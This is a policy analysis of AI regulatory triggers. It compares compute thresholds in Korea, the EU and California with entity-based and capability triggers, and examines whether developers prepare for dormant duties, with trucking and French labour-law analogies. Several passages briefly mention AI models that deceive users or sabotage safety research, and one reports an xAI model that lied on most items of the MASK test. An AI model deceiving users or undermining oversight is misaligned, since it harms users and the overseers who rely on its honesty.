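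Min is probably wrong about "ever". Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, gave a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, so the compute threshold alone is unlikely to keep the Korean duty from applying for long. The act's two other conditions might, and so might a ministry that believes no model qualifies. Lowering the threshold would not change those conditions or the ministry's belief.

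Much of the Korean criticism is not about compute. *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (Sangeun Lee, 2025) reported that civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent". They complained that the definition of high-risk AI was too narrow, that hospitals, banks and employers using AI had no duties, and that fines would come late. Lee's example of a system that would probably escape regulation was the robotic patrol dogs at a Hyundai Steel plant, which critics said the company could use to monitor workers. Jang Yeo-kyung, who directs the Institute for Digital Rights in Seoul, made a similar case in an interview for the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)*. Jang worries about hiring software that nobody can explain, and about an abandoned airport surveillance project whose contractors had trained their systems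 on about 170 million immigration records.

Developers can build systems like these with a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations, so lowering the Korean threshold to the European one would do nothing for the people these groups want to protect. Those people need rules about how organisations use AI, whatever the system's size. Seungmin Helen Lee (2026), in a paper for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, lists "ineffective thresholds" among the objections of Korean civil society. But she recommends clearer definitions, larger fines and a phased timetable, and her recommendations do not include a lower compute threshold.

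Hooker's argument against a threshold above every existing system is better, because it doesn't assume that future systems will stay below it. Hooker argued that the models in use in mid-2024 already posed considerable risks, yet governments were assigning their few technical staff to dangers nobody had observed. Governments that wanted to do this should at least say which future dangers they meant and why these deserved attention. Otherwise, a threshold set too high becomes "decorative".

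The obvious lower threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The EU already uses it, Heim and Koessler's own safety margin points to it, and Anthropic proposed it in a 2026 dispute over California's threshold. Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. That is about twice as many as the higher threshold would cover, so the regulatory burden would grow by less than a tenfold cut suggests.

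Some specialists want a higher trigger instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the most detailed technical work on the EU's threshold recommends raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. That would narrow the European duty while critics elsewhere are asking for broader ones.

A threshold of 10^25 operations would bind several companies at once, which answers the complaint about empty promises. It would still cover the rich company and miss the small one, whose model used less than a third of that compute.

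### Whether training compute measures danger

Critics on the industry side also think the Korean threshold gives false comfort, and they conclude that it should be removed. *Korea's Basic AI Act Risks Stalling the Engine It Seeks to Build* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank close to the technology industry, warned of an "illusion of safety" and excessive paperwork for firms. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) proposed that Korea's AI safety institute test models after release, so that oversight would be based on performance rather than "arbitrary training inputs".

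Hooker makes the technical case for that view. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, does worse than Meta's later Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among those with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. She attributes much of the gain to cleaner data, better training methods and small models that learn from the output of large ones, none of which needs much extra training compute.

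These comparisons use parameter counts, but the laws set their triggers in training operations. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion. By the six-times rule, Falcon took about 3.8×10^24 FLOP and the smaller model about 7.2×10^23. The smaller model, which performed better, had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth as much compute. It also came out later, when methods had improved. Hooker's evidence is therefore strong against a threshold that stays fixed for years, but weaker against the claim that, among general-purpose models released at about the same time, the ones trained with the most compute tend to be the most capable.

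Some of her other objections would hold even if methods stopped changing. Two models trained with equal compute are treated the same, even if only one was trained to refuse dangerous requests. A model that serves many languages needs more compute than one that serves a single language equally well, so a single threshold penalises it. A product may consist of several models working in sequence, each well below the threshold. Nobody has shown that any particular danger appears at 10^25 or 10^26, because researchers are still bad at predicting which abilities will emerge at which scale.

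The executive order set a separate, lower threshold for biological models. One protein model exceeded it sixfold, but Hooker saw no sign that this model or others like it were much riskier than their predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts to a percentile of the models released each year, and combine it with an index built from several measures of performance. A threshold set at the top tenth, for example, would always cover some models, even if those models were all harmless. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on her essay, repeats the call for moving thresholds and clearer counting rules. Hooker led Cohere's research arm, and her examples include the company's own smaller and multilingual models. Cohere therefore had an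 interest in the argument, although that doesn't make the leaderboard scores wrong.

Governor Newsom gave two such reasons when he vetoed SB 1047. He said that by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to large models even for trivial tasks, without considering where a model was used or whether it handled sensitive data or was used for critical decisions. He accepted that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

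Both objections apply equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. That law imposed much lighter duties, which suggests that an imperfect threshold bothered him less when crossing it had minor consequences.

Newsom's second objection suggests regulating how AI is used. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this would be a poor substitute. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can't be expected to notice, and they may be the ones it deceives. Rules on use can also apply very broadly. A Texas bill considered in early 2025 would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs or services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write both, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

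### Computation after training

In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released early versions of o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Such models do better when they have more time, which takes more computation. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

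The compute a model uses to answer a question can vary enormously. A model with 10^11 active parameters uses about 2×10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If somebody has it make a hundred attempts of 50,000 tokens each and keeps the best, the total is 10^18, or 5,000 times as much. The model's training compute is the same in both cases.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU's act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code, and found that none attaches duties to the computation used to run a model after training. The American state laws don't either, because they count only the computation used for training and modification. Ansari suggests, as an illustration, that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons at length. Caputo (2025), in a draft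 paper, warned that regulators were becoming less able to forecast a model's capabilities from the size of its first training stage.

A law could not simply add this computation to the training total, because the threshold would then measure popularity. A mediocre chatbot of the same size that produced a trillion tokens a day would accumulate 10^26 operations in about 500 days. Ansari instead examines ways to monitor and restrict the running of models. Of twenty such mechanisms, fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already use, but none would work against a capable government running the model itself. Monitoring individual queries also intrudes on users' privacy far more than counting the operations in a training run. Ansari concludes that training-compute thresholds are still useful for a first screening but can't be the whole regime, and most defenders of the thresholds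 would accept that.

### Triggers based on the company

Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that such thresholds give developers one more reason to use less compute. He and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed an entity-based trigger, which depends on the developer as a whole. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

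Because plans count, the duty can begin before a large training run does, which preserves one of the main advantages of a compute threshold. It would also apply to existing companies, since several were already spending more than $1 billion a year when the proposal appeared. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are building the most advanced systems.

They compare AI with banks and medicines. A drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory, so regulators approve drugs one at a time. Bad management can suddenly make a bank's products dangerous, so regulators supervise the bank. Some AI dangers likewise have little to do with any one model. A spy might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or a developer might use a model internally to trade on financial markets. Two models might also be dangerous together even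 if neither is dangerous alone.

Company-wide duties also avoid some awkward definitions. Nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counted as new, because the company would report at regular intervals on everything it was training, storing or offering. The law also wouldn't have to settle how to count compute for a model that continues to learn after release, or for one whose design came from a model large enough to be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that states would answer these questions differently, so that the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. So far California, New York and Illinois have avoided this by using nearly identical text.

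The sample text counts spending on models meant to reason at a level "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a company's lawyers could argue at length about which projects have that aim. Companies might also split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such splitting in banking and labour law by treating companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms.

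SB 53 uses a mixed trigger that their paper also discusses, in which training one very large model brings the whole company under the law. Defenders of compute thresholds can fairly object to its revenue condition, since revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory can have billions from investors but no revenue, and a profitable retailer may have no AI that poses a serious risk. Spending on AI research is a closer proxy, although it measures effort rather than results.

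### Triggers based on what a model can do

A capability trigger makes the duty depend on test results. A regulator decides which abilities matter, such as finding ways into secure computer systems, and what score brings the duty into force. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado argues that Congress should give this job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, which would update the definition as models improve. Her main complaint is that models with identical capabilities can fall under different rules because one took less compute to train. She wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of ITIF, so the two organizations are not independent sources.

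The EU's AI Act already lets regulators identify high-impact capabilities through "indicators and benchmarks" as well as training compute. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, considers a developer that uses a very large model to train a smaller one with nearly the same abilities, keeping the smaller one below the act's threshold of 10^25 operations. The tactic might fail because regulators could still use the other measures. The act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, as Maldonado notes, so some models will always have them. A trigger based on an absolute ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a bioweapon, could apply to no model for years.

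Whoever writes the test must also decide how much help the model gets. A model that fails when it answers immediately may pass with a hundred attempts and access to other software. A fair test would allow the model at least as much computation as a determined attacker could afford, and that amount grows as chips get cheaper.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's more basic objection is that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to recognise them, and that finding out is one of the main purposes of regulation. A law that applies only after someone has found a dangerous property also gives developers a reason not to look for one. The pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic suggests this worry is realistic. Ball and Ramakrishnan do allow that a cautiously drafted law might cover any developer whose model clearly shows a highly dangerous ability.

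### How each trigger treats the two companies

| Trigger | What regulators must measure | When the duty can start | Small company, capable model | Rich company, weak model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^26 | Operations | Before or during training | Missed | Covered |
| Training compute above 10^25 | Operations | Before or during training | Missed | Covered |
| AI research spending above $1 billion | Past and planned spending | Before training, if the company plans to spend enough | Missed | Covered if its whole AI budget is large enough |
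| Compute above 10^26 and revenue above $500 million | Operations and last year's revenue | During training | Missed | Covered |
| Dangerous capability | Test results | After testing | Covered once somebody tests the model | Not covered |

The capability trigger classifies both companies correctly, but late. By the time anyone knows what the small company's model can do, a thief may have copied it or the company may have published it. Defenders of compute thresholds make this their main reply. Heim and Koessler call the argument over which kind of threshold is better "misguided", and describe capability thresholds as a supplement to compute thresholds, though one that may matter more in future. The defenders' reply doesn't help with the small company, which would never have had to test anything under a compute threshold.

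Covering a rich company with a weak model is a smaller mistake than it looks. The model needs little attention, but a company that can pay for a training run of 2×10^26 FLOP may build a better one next year, and a regulator would learn something from how the company stores its models and vets its staff. Under an entity-based trigger, covering such companies is the purpose of the law.

The entity-based trigger would also cover many of the models that critics cite against compute thresholds. These models are capable despite being trained with relatively little compute, and they often come from companies that a spending test would cover, as with OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama-3 8B. The trigger would miss such models from small developers. New York's original law partly addressed this gap by covering models distilled from larger ones, meaning models trained on a larger model's output. According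 to Maldonado, the March 2026 amendments removed that provision.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their proposal may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to many small developers, a situation for which they have no "very good answer." Strict controls on who may possess or use capable models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between governments. They are most confident in supporting heavy investment to protect critical infrastructure against attacks that use AI.

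## Whether a dormant duty changes what developers do

Defenders of a high threshold expect developers to prepare for a duty before it binds them, which could make a law useful even while no model meets its trigger. If a company became more careful after a law passed, the law may not be the reason, because developers wrote their first safety policies at about the same time as governments wrote the first rules, and both were reacting to the same models. The most useful cases are companies that acted just before a known date or gave the law as their reason.

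### Reporting under the executive order

Because Executive Order 14110 covered planned training, it could bind a company before any model reached its threshold. It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the federal government demand information from companies for national defence. In January 2024 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, said her department was using the act to make companies report "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. On 26 January the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the kind of model the order described.

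By the first anniversary of the Biden administration's executive order on AI, companies had told the government about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The department gave no names or numbers. The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing such reports unless the President decides that secrecy would harm national defence. The public therefore can't tell whether xAI, for instance, reported its plans for Grok 3.

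The survey is the clearest sign that a duty can have an effect before any finished model meets its threshold. Companies were legally required to respond, and they told the government about plans they normally keep from competitors. The effect on safety is much less clear. Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, companies only had to hand over the results of tests they had chosen to run. Nothing in the department's account suggests that a company ran an extra test, improved its security or changed a training plan because it had to report.

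In September 2024 BIS proposed making the reports routine. A company would have to notify BIS every quarter if it was using more than 10^26 operations to train a model or planned to within six months. It would also have to report acquiring a very large computing cluster. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A run planned half a year ahead would appear in two notices before it began, so the government would have had months of warning. A company that stopped such work would still have to confirm for seven quarters that it had nothing to report.

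BIS estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It had already surveyed the companies, so it may have kept the range wide to protect confidential answers. It expected the paperwork to take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. A company about to spend $100 million on a training run would hardly change its plans to avoid that.

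The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to the entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) in AGORA's database of AI policies. Two months later President Trump revoked the executive order it depended on. The quarterly notices never started, and the order's reporting duty ended. A new executive order in 2026 again singled out the most advanced models, but it relies on voluntary oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Any company that had prepared early for quarterly reporting wasted its effort. A developer that remembers this might sensibly wait until a duty is about to apply before doing much to prepare for it.

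### Company policies came before the laws

The order of events makes it hard to credit the statutes with the industry's basic safety practices.

| Date | Companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | |
| October 2023 | | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| January 2024 | | Commerce Department sends its survey |
| May 2024 | Major developers make safety pledges at a summit in Seoul | |
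| September 2024 | | BIS proposes quarterly reports; Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| January 2025 | | Trump revokes the order |
| May 2025 | Anthropic activates its stricter ASL-3 safeguards | |
| September 2025 | | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic publishes a framework for complying with SB 53 | |
| January 2026 | | SB 53 takes effect |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause | |
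| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes its own compliance framework | |

Anthropic published its policy six weeks before Biden signed the order and two years before California enacted SB 53. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. At the Seoul summit, the major American developers promised governments that they would maintain and follow such policies and set risk thresholds that would trigger particular safeguards, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The article presents the findings of the Midas Project, which monitors whether AI companies keep their promises. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that published safety frameworks after the summit.

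One of the twelve is Naver, a South Korean internet company with no known model near 10^26 operations. The promises made in Seoul are a more likely reason for its framework than a compute threshold. xAI published a draft in February 2025 that was mostly placeholders, then a fuller version that August, six months after its own deadline. It could have been responding to SB 53, which California's legislature was considering at the time, or keeping its promise late.

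Legislators also took ideas from the companies. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that the bill's requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. Gallagher, who is far more critical of the industry, agrees that legislators built on the voluntary frameworks, and thinks they had to in order to pass anything. The first frameworks came before anyone had drafted the statute, so they can't have been preparation for it, but they may have been a response to the prospect of regulation in general. Anthropic hoped from the start that policies like its own would become industry standards or shape later laws. But if the prospect of some law is enough to make companies act, that is little reason to enact a particular threshold early.

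SB 53 mainly added penalties and gave the state more information. A company that breaks its own framework can now be fined up to $1 million per violation. Large developers must submit summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether they have changed anything inside the companies.

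*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while public bodies check their claims. It presents that evidence mainly as a guide for later policy. A law designed this way could work as intended without making any developer safer in its first year.

### What developers published under SB 53

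Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. The company was the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them. It also describes how Anthropic sorts models into risk tiers, protects their weights and responds to incidents.

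Anthropic clearly wrote this document because of the law. It gave compliance as the document's purpose and published it just before the deadline. As Zhu points out, Anthropic's promise to explain any material update within thirty days also follows the statute almost word for word. The law probably had much less effect on the practices the document describes. Anthropic wrote that much of the document had evolved from what the company had done "for years".

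OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May. The company says it is both its framework under the Californian law and a public summary of the one it needs under the EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show compliance with the AI Act. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements", while OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them.

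Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, found that these frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, fully independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

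Five companies acted as deadlines approached, which is decent evidence that the deadlines mattered, though we can't separate California's influence from Europe's. It is weaker evidence that dormant duties change what developers do, because these companies knew when the rules would apply and several had probably passed the thresholds already. A developer with a model at a tenth of the threshold has no date to work towards, and may expect the law to change before its models reach the threshold.

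Gallagher thinks SB 53 made matters worse in one respect. Anthropic now has a detailed voluntary policy and a thinner, legally binding one. In Gallagher's account, the binding document defines tiers of risk without attaching any binding safeguards to them. A company that can be fined for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less in the binding document. OpenAI's two frameworks fit the same pattern. But a company that operates under several laws may simply want one short document that satisfies them all. Neither company had a legally binding framework before, so even a thin one takes nothing away from the public unless companies let their voluntary policies weaken.

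### The complaint against OpenAI

In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving users or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks, so breaking the framework could now mean a fine.

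OpenAI denied breaking the law. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal safety advisers had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests.

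The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the world's best scores on benchmarks of independent work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.

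Under SB 53, the state can fine OpenAI for breaking rules that OpenAI wrote, but the complaint shows that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had warned of this before the law took effect. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, complained that the law asks companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. OpenAI complied if its own reading is right, but if the Midas Project's is, the threat of a fine was not enough to delay a release that the company wanted to make.

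### When a company's own trigger comes near

Voluntary policies are the best available evidence of what developers do as a trigger approaches, because some of those policies' triggers have been reached. Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and the company defined the third, ASL-3, in detail long before it had a model that needed it. ASL-3's requirements included protection against people with modest resources and expertise who wanted help with chemical or biological weapons.

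To meet that standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025, twenty months after it first published the policy. Anthropic says the policy led it to build stronger protections at a reasonable cost. This is the strongest case of a developer preparing for a conditional duty before the condition was met, but it rests on the company's own account, and Anthropic had other reasons to keep its product from helping terrorists. Some other companies built similar classifiers to block biological weapons material, though Anthropic thinks its example encouraged them.

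The trigger did not work quite as planned. Anthropic's models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company adopted the safeguards as a precaution, without having established that its models had crossed the threshold.

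Anthropic had left the safeguards for ASL-4 and above largely undefined. As those levels came closer, it concluded that a single company might be unable to meet their requirements. It cited a RAND report on model security, which found that stopping the most capable national intelligence agencies was "currently not possible". In February 2026, before reaching those levels, Anthropic rewrote the policy. It separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, dropped the commitment to pause if safeguards weren't ready, and published safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions since then, the latest on 8 July.

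The same company therefore prepared for a trigger that was close, well defined and practical to meet, and changed the rules for those it thought it couldn't meet. Its rivals' behaviour was no more reassuring. OpenAI clarified its framework in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex, when the disputed condition was already relevant. In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, by Gallagher's account, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, on the grounds that the limit did not apply to coding models.

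Zhu measured such changes more systematically, tracing 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions. About 75 per cent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In their own accounts of the revisions, the companies failed to identify 64 per cent of the material changes by a strict test and 30 per cent by a lenient one. They left 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment unannounced, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened one.

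These figures need some caution because a language model did the first round of coding and only the author checked it by hand. A commitment that became stronger in one way and weaker in another counted as weakened, which raises the figure for weakened commitments. The study also doesn't establish that companies weakened commitments because a trigger was near. Some may have removed promises that turned out to be useless. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies steadily strengthen their safeguards as their models improve.

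A developer can't rewrite a statute in the same way, but much of that advantage is lost under SB 53 because the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days. Zhu argues that the law should also require a list of every change, since a general justification may not mention the commitments that were removed. Anthropic publishes such a list for its compliance framework, covering four versions up to July 2026, but it has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the list against them.

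### The rush to buy trucks

Advance notice of a regulation can also speed up the activity it is meant to make cleaner or safer. *Anticipation and environmental regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2018) studied American sales of the heaviest class of freight truck around the introduction of stricter emission standards in 2007, which the Environmental Protection Agency had announced in 2001. The standards applied only to new trucks, so a haulage company that bought early could run a dirtier truck for its whole working life.

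Buyers had reasons to order trucks before the standards took effect. The agency expected the standards to add about $3,200 to the price of a truck at first, and $4,600 to its lifetime operating costs. Manufacturers and industry analysts predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000 on vehicles that could cost well over $100,000. Hauliers also distrusted the unfamiliar technology, and some analysts advised them to buy early.

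In a 2017 working paper, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins used monthly truck sales from 1991 to 2015 to estimate normal sales, accounting for economic output, oil prices, the time of year and each year's average. They then compared actual sales with that estimate around the time the standards took effect. Buyers bought about 4,450 more trucks than expected in each of the seven months before, equal to 31 per cent of average monthly sales, and about 5,230 fewer in each of the seven months after. The increase and decrease were too close in size for the data to distinguish, which suggests that companies mostly bought trucks earlier rather than buying more overall.

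The rush totaled 31,164 trucks over seven months. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins estimate that it caused up to $118 million in environmental damage over those trucks' lifetimes, or roughly $3,800 per truck. Early buying also had a benefit, because the new trucks replaced some of the oldest and dirtiest ones. To avoid such a rush, they suggest phasing in standards or rewarding companies that comply early.

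The timing is strong evidence that the regulation caused the rush, but the study had no comparison group, and oil prices also rose 66 per cent in 2007. Truck sales in Canada and Mexico were considered for comparison, but those countries adopted similar standards at about the same time. American car sales were rejected because oil prices and the economy affect cars differently. The estimated rush ranges from about 2,200 to 7,400 trucks a month, depending on how many months the calculation includes.

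Other evidence is mixed. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that truck production rose by 20 to 23 per cent in the six months before an earlier standard. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no effect as strong around the standards of 1998, 2002 or 2010, which were cheaper to meet and mostly relied on familiar technology. ERM (2022), a consultancy, used cars and light trucks as its comparison and found no evidence that buying ahead of four sets of standards had affected employment in truck manufacturing. Factories can raise output without hiring, so this doesn't rule out a rush in sales. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says ‘No Evidence’ of Truck Prebuys* (2022) reports that Kenny Vieth, an industry analyst, called it "nonsense" to claim more broadly that such rushes had never happened.

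The truck case applies most directly to AI laws with a fixed starting date. A developer that released a model in December 2025 didn't have to publish the transparency report that SB 53 would have required a month later. Avoiding the report saved very little compared with the cost of training, so developers had little reason to hurry. A law like SB 1047, with expensive duties that began before training, would have given them a much better reason to start large runs before it took effect. New York's and Illinois's laws start to apply in January 2027, but the largest developers already have similar duties in California and would gain little by rushing.

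When a dormant duty depends only on compute, a developer that wants to avoid it has to train a smaller model. Training a very large model sooner just makes the duty apply sooner.

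## Whether developers keep training runs just under the threshold

A developer that wants to stay below a compute threshold has to train a smaller model than it would otherwise choose, which is usually a worse product. The duties are the same whether a run passes 10^26 operations by 1 per cent or by a factor of ten. A developer whose preferred run is slightly above the threshold can therefore avoid them by training a slightly smaller model, while one whose preferred run is far above it would lose much more in quality than it gained by avoiding them. If many developers act on this, there will be an excess of models just below the threshold and a shortage just above it.

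### What a smaller run costs

Researchers use a number called loss to measure how badly a language model predicts text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, with an exponent of about 0.05. A developer can use that exponent to estimate what a cut would do:

loss after the cut ÷ loss before = (compute before ÷ compute after)^0.05

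Suppose a developer would train with 1.3×10^26 operations without the law. Cutting the run to 10^26 raises the loss by a factor of 1.3^0.05, or about 1.3 per cent. A developer that would have used 10^27 operations must cut its run tenfold, which raises the loss by about 12 per cent.

The exponent is an older estimate, and the percentages are only illustrative. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) found the 2020 estimate biased, partly because it came from small models and partly because it ignored the portion of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted a single curve to newer data and got an exponent of 0.044. When it allowed the curve to bend, it got about 0.032 for larger runs. With an exponent of 0.032, the two cuts would raise the loss by 0.8 and 7.6 per cent.

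Nobody has a reliable way to convert loss into money, so the next example assumes that every doubling of compute adds the same amount to a model's lifetime earnings. It also assumes that 10^26 operations cost $125 million, the 2024 cost calculated earlier. Each developer would then enlarge its planned run until the earnings from a little more compute no longer exceeded its cost. The table gives the cost of cutting four such runs to 10^26 operations.

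| Preferred run | Rise in loss (exponent 0.05) | Compute saved | Earnings given up | Net cost of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1×10^26 | 0.5% | $12.5 million | $13.1 million | $0.6 million |
| 1.3×10^26 | 1.3% | $37.5 million | $42.6 million | $5.1 million |
| 2×10^26 | 3.5% | $125 million | $173 million | $48 million |
| 10^27 | 12% | $1.1 billion | $2.9 billion | $1.8 billion |

Shrinking a training run slightly costs a developer very little, because the last operations in its plan were worth barely more than they cost. For planned runs just above the threshold, the net cost of cutting down to it grows roughly with the square of the size of the cut, so a duty must cost about four times as much to double the range of runs worth shrinking.

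Staying below the threshold also gets more expensive every year. If preferred training runs grow fourfold a year, in line with the industry trend, the developer that wanted 1.3×10^26 operations this year will want 5.2×10^26 next year. At unchanged prices, holding its run at 10^26 would then cost about $550 million, compared with $5 million this year. A developer at the frontier might therefore delay crossing the threshold by one model but would be unlikely to stay below it for long, while a smaller company whose budget hardly grows could stay below it for years.

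### The price of crossing in California

Complying with SB 53 is cheap by these standards. Suppose a large developer needs ten extra staff, at $300,000 a year each, to maintain its framework, write transparency reports and send the state its summaries of internal risks. If it trains one model above the threshold each year, avoiding this $3 million annual cost would justify shrinking the run to just under the threshold only if the developer would otherwise have used up to about 1.2×10^26 operations. A developer with revenue below $500 million has fewer duties, so it would save even less.

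The fines make little difference to this calculation. A company that complies doesn't pay them, and the maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 1 per cent of the cost of the training run.

However, executives may dislike being held to a published framework more than the staff costs of the paperwork. Critics held OpenAI to its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example. But many companies near the threshold had already published voluntary frameworks, and critics were already holding them to those.

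The act's definition of a frontier developer further weakens the incentive to stay under the threshold. It covers anyone who "has trained" a model above the threshold, so a company that has crossed it once keeps its company-wide duties whatever it trains next. Keeping its next model smaller would exempt it only from that model's transparency report. The incentive therefore applies mostly to developers that have never crossed the threshold.

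SB 1047 would have given developers a stronger reason to stay under its threshold, because it could have blocked a release. A developer that feared losing the right to sell a $200 million model might have given up a good deal of capability to avoid being covered.

### French firms and American banks

Economists have looked for the same behaviour in other industries, where they have far more data. French firms with 50 or more workers must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and report detailed information on their employees to the labour ministry. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied all French firms between 1995 and 2007 to see how these rules affected firm size.

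The number of firms normally falls with size in a regular pattern called a power law. The economists used this pattern to estimate how many firms of each size France would have had without the rules. France actually had more firms than expected just below 50 workers and fewer just above. In manufacturing in 2000, many more French firms had exactly 49 workers than exactly 50. The United States, which didn't have the French rules, shows no such excess just below 50.

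Garicano and colleagues estimated from the size of the distortion that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour would. In an illustrative version of their model, even a 1 per cent labour tax plus a one-off cost of 7 per cent of one worker's wage leaves no firms with between 50 and 60 workers.

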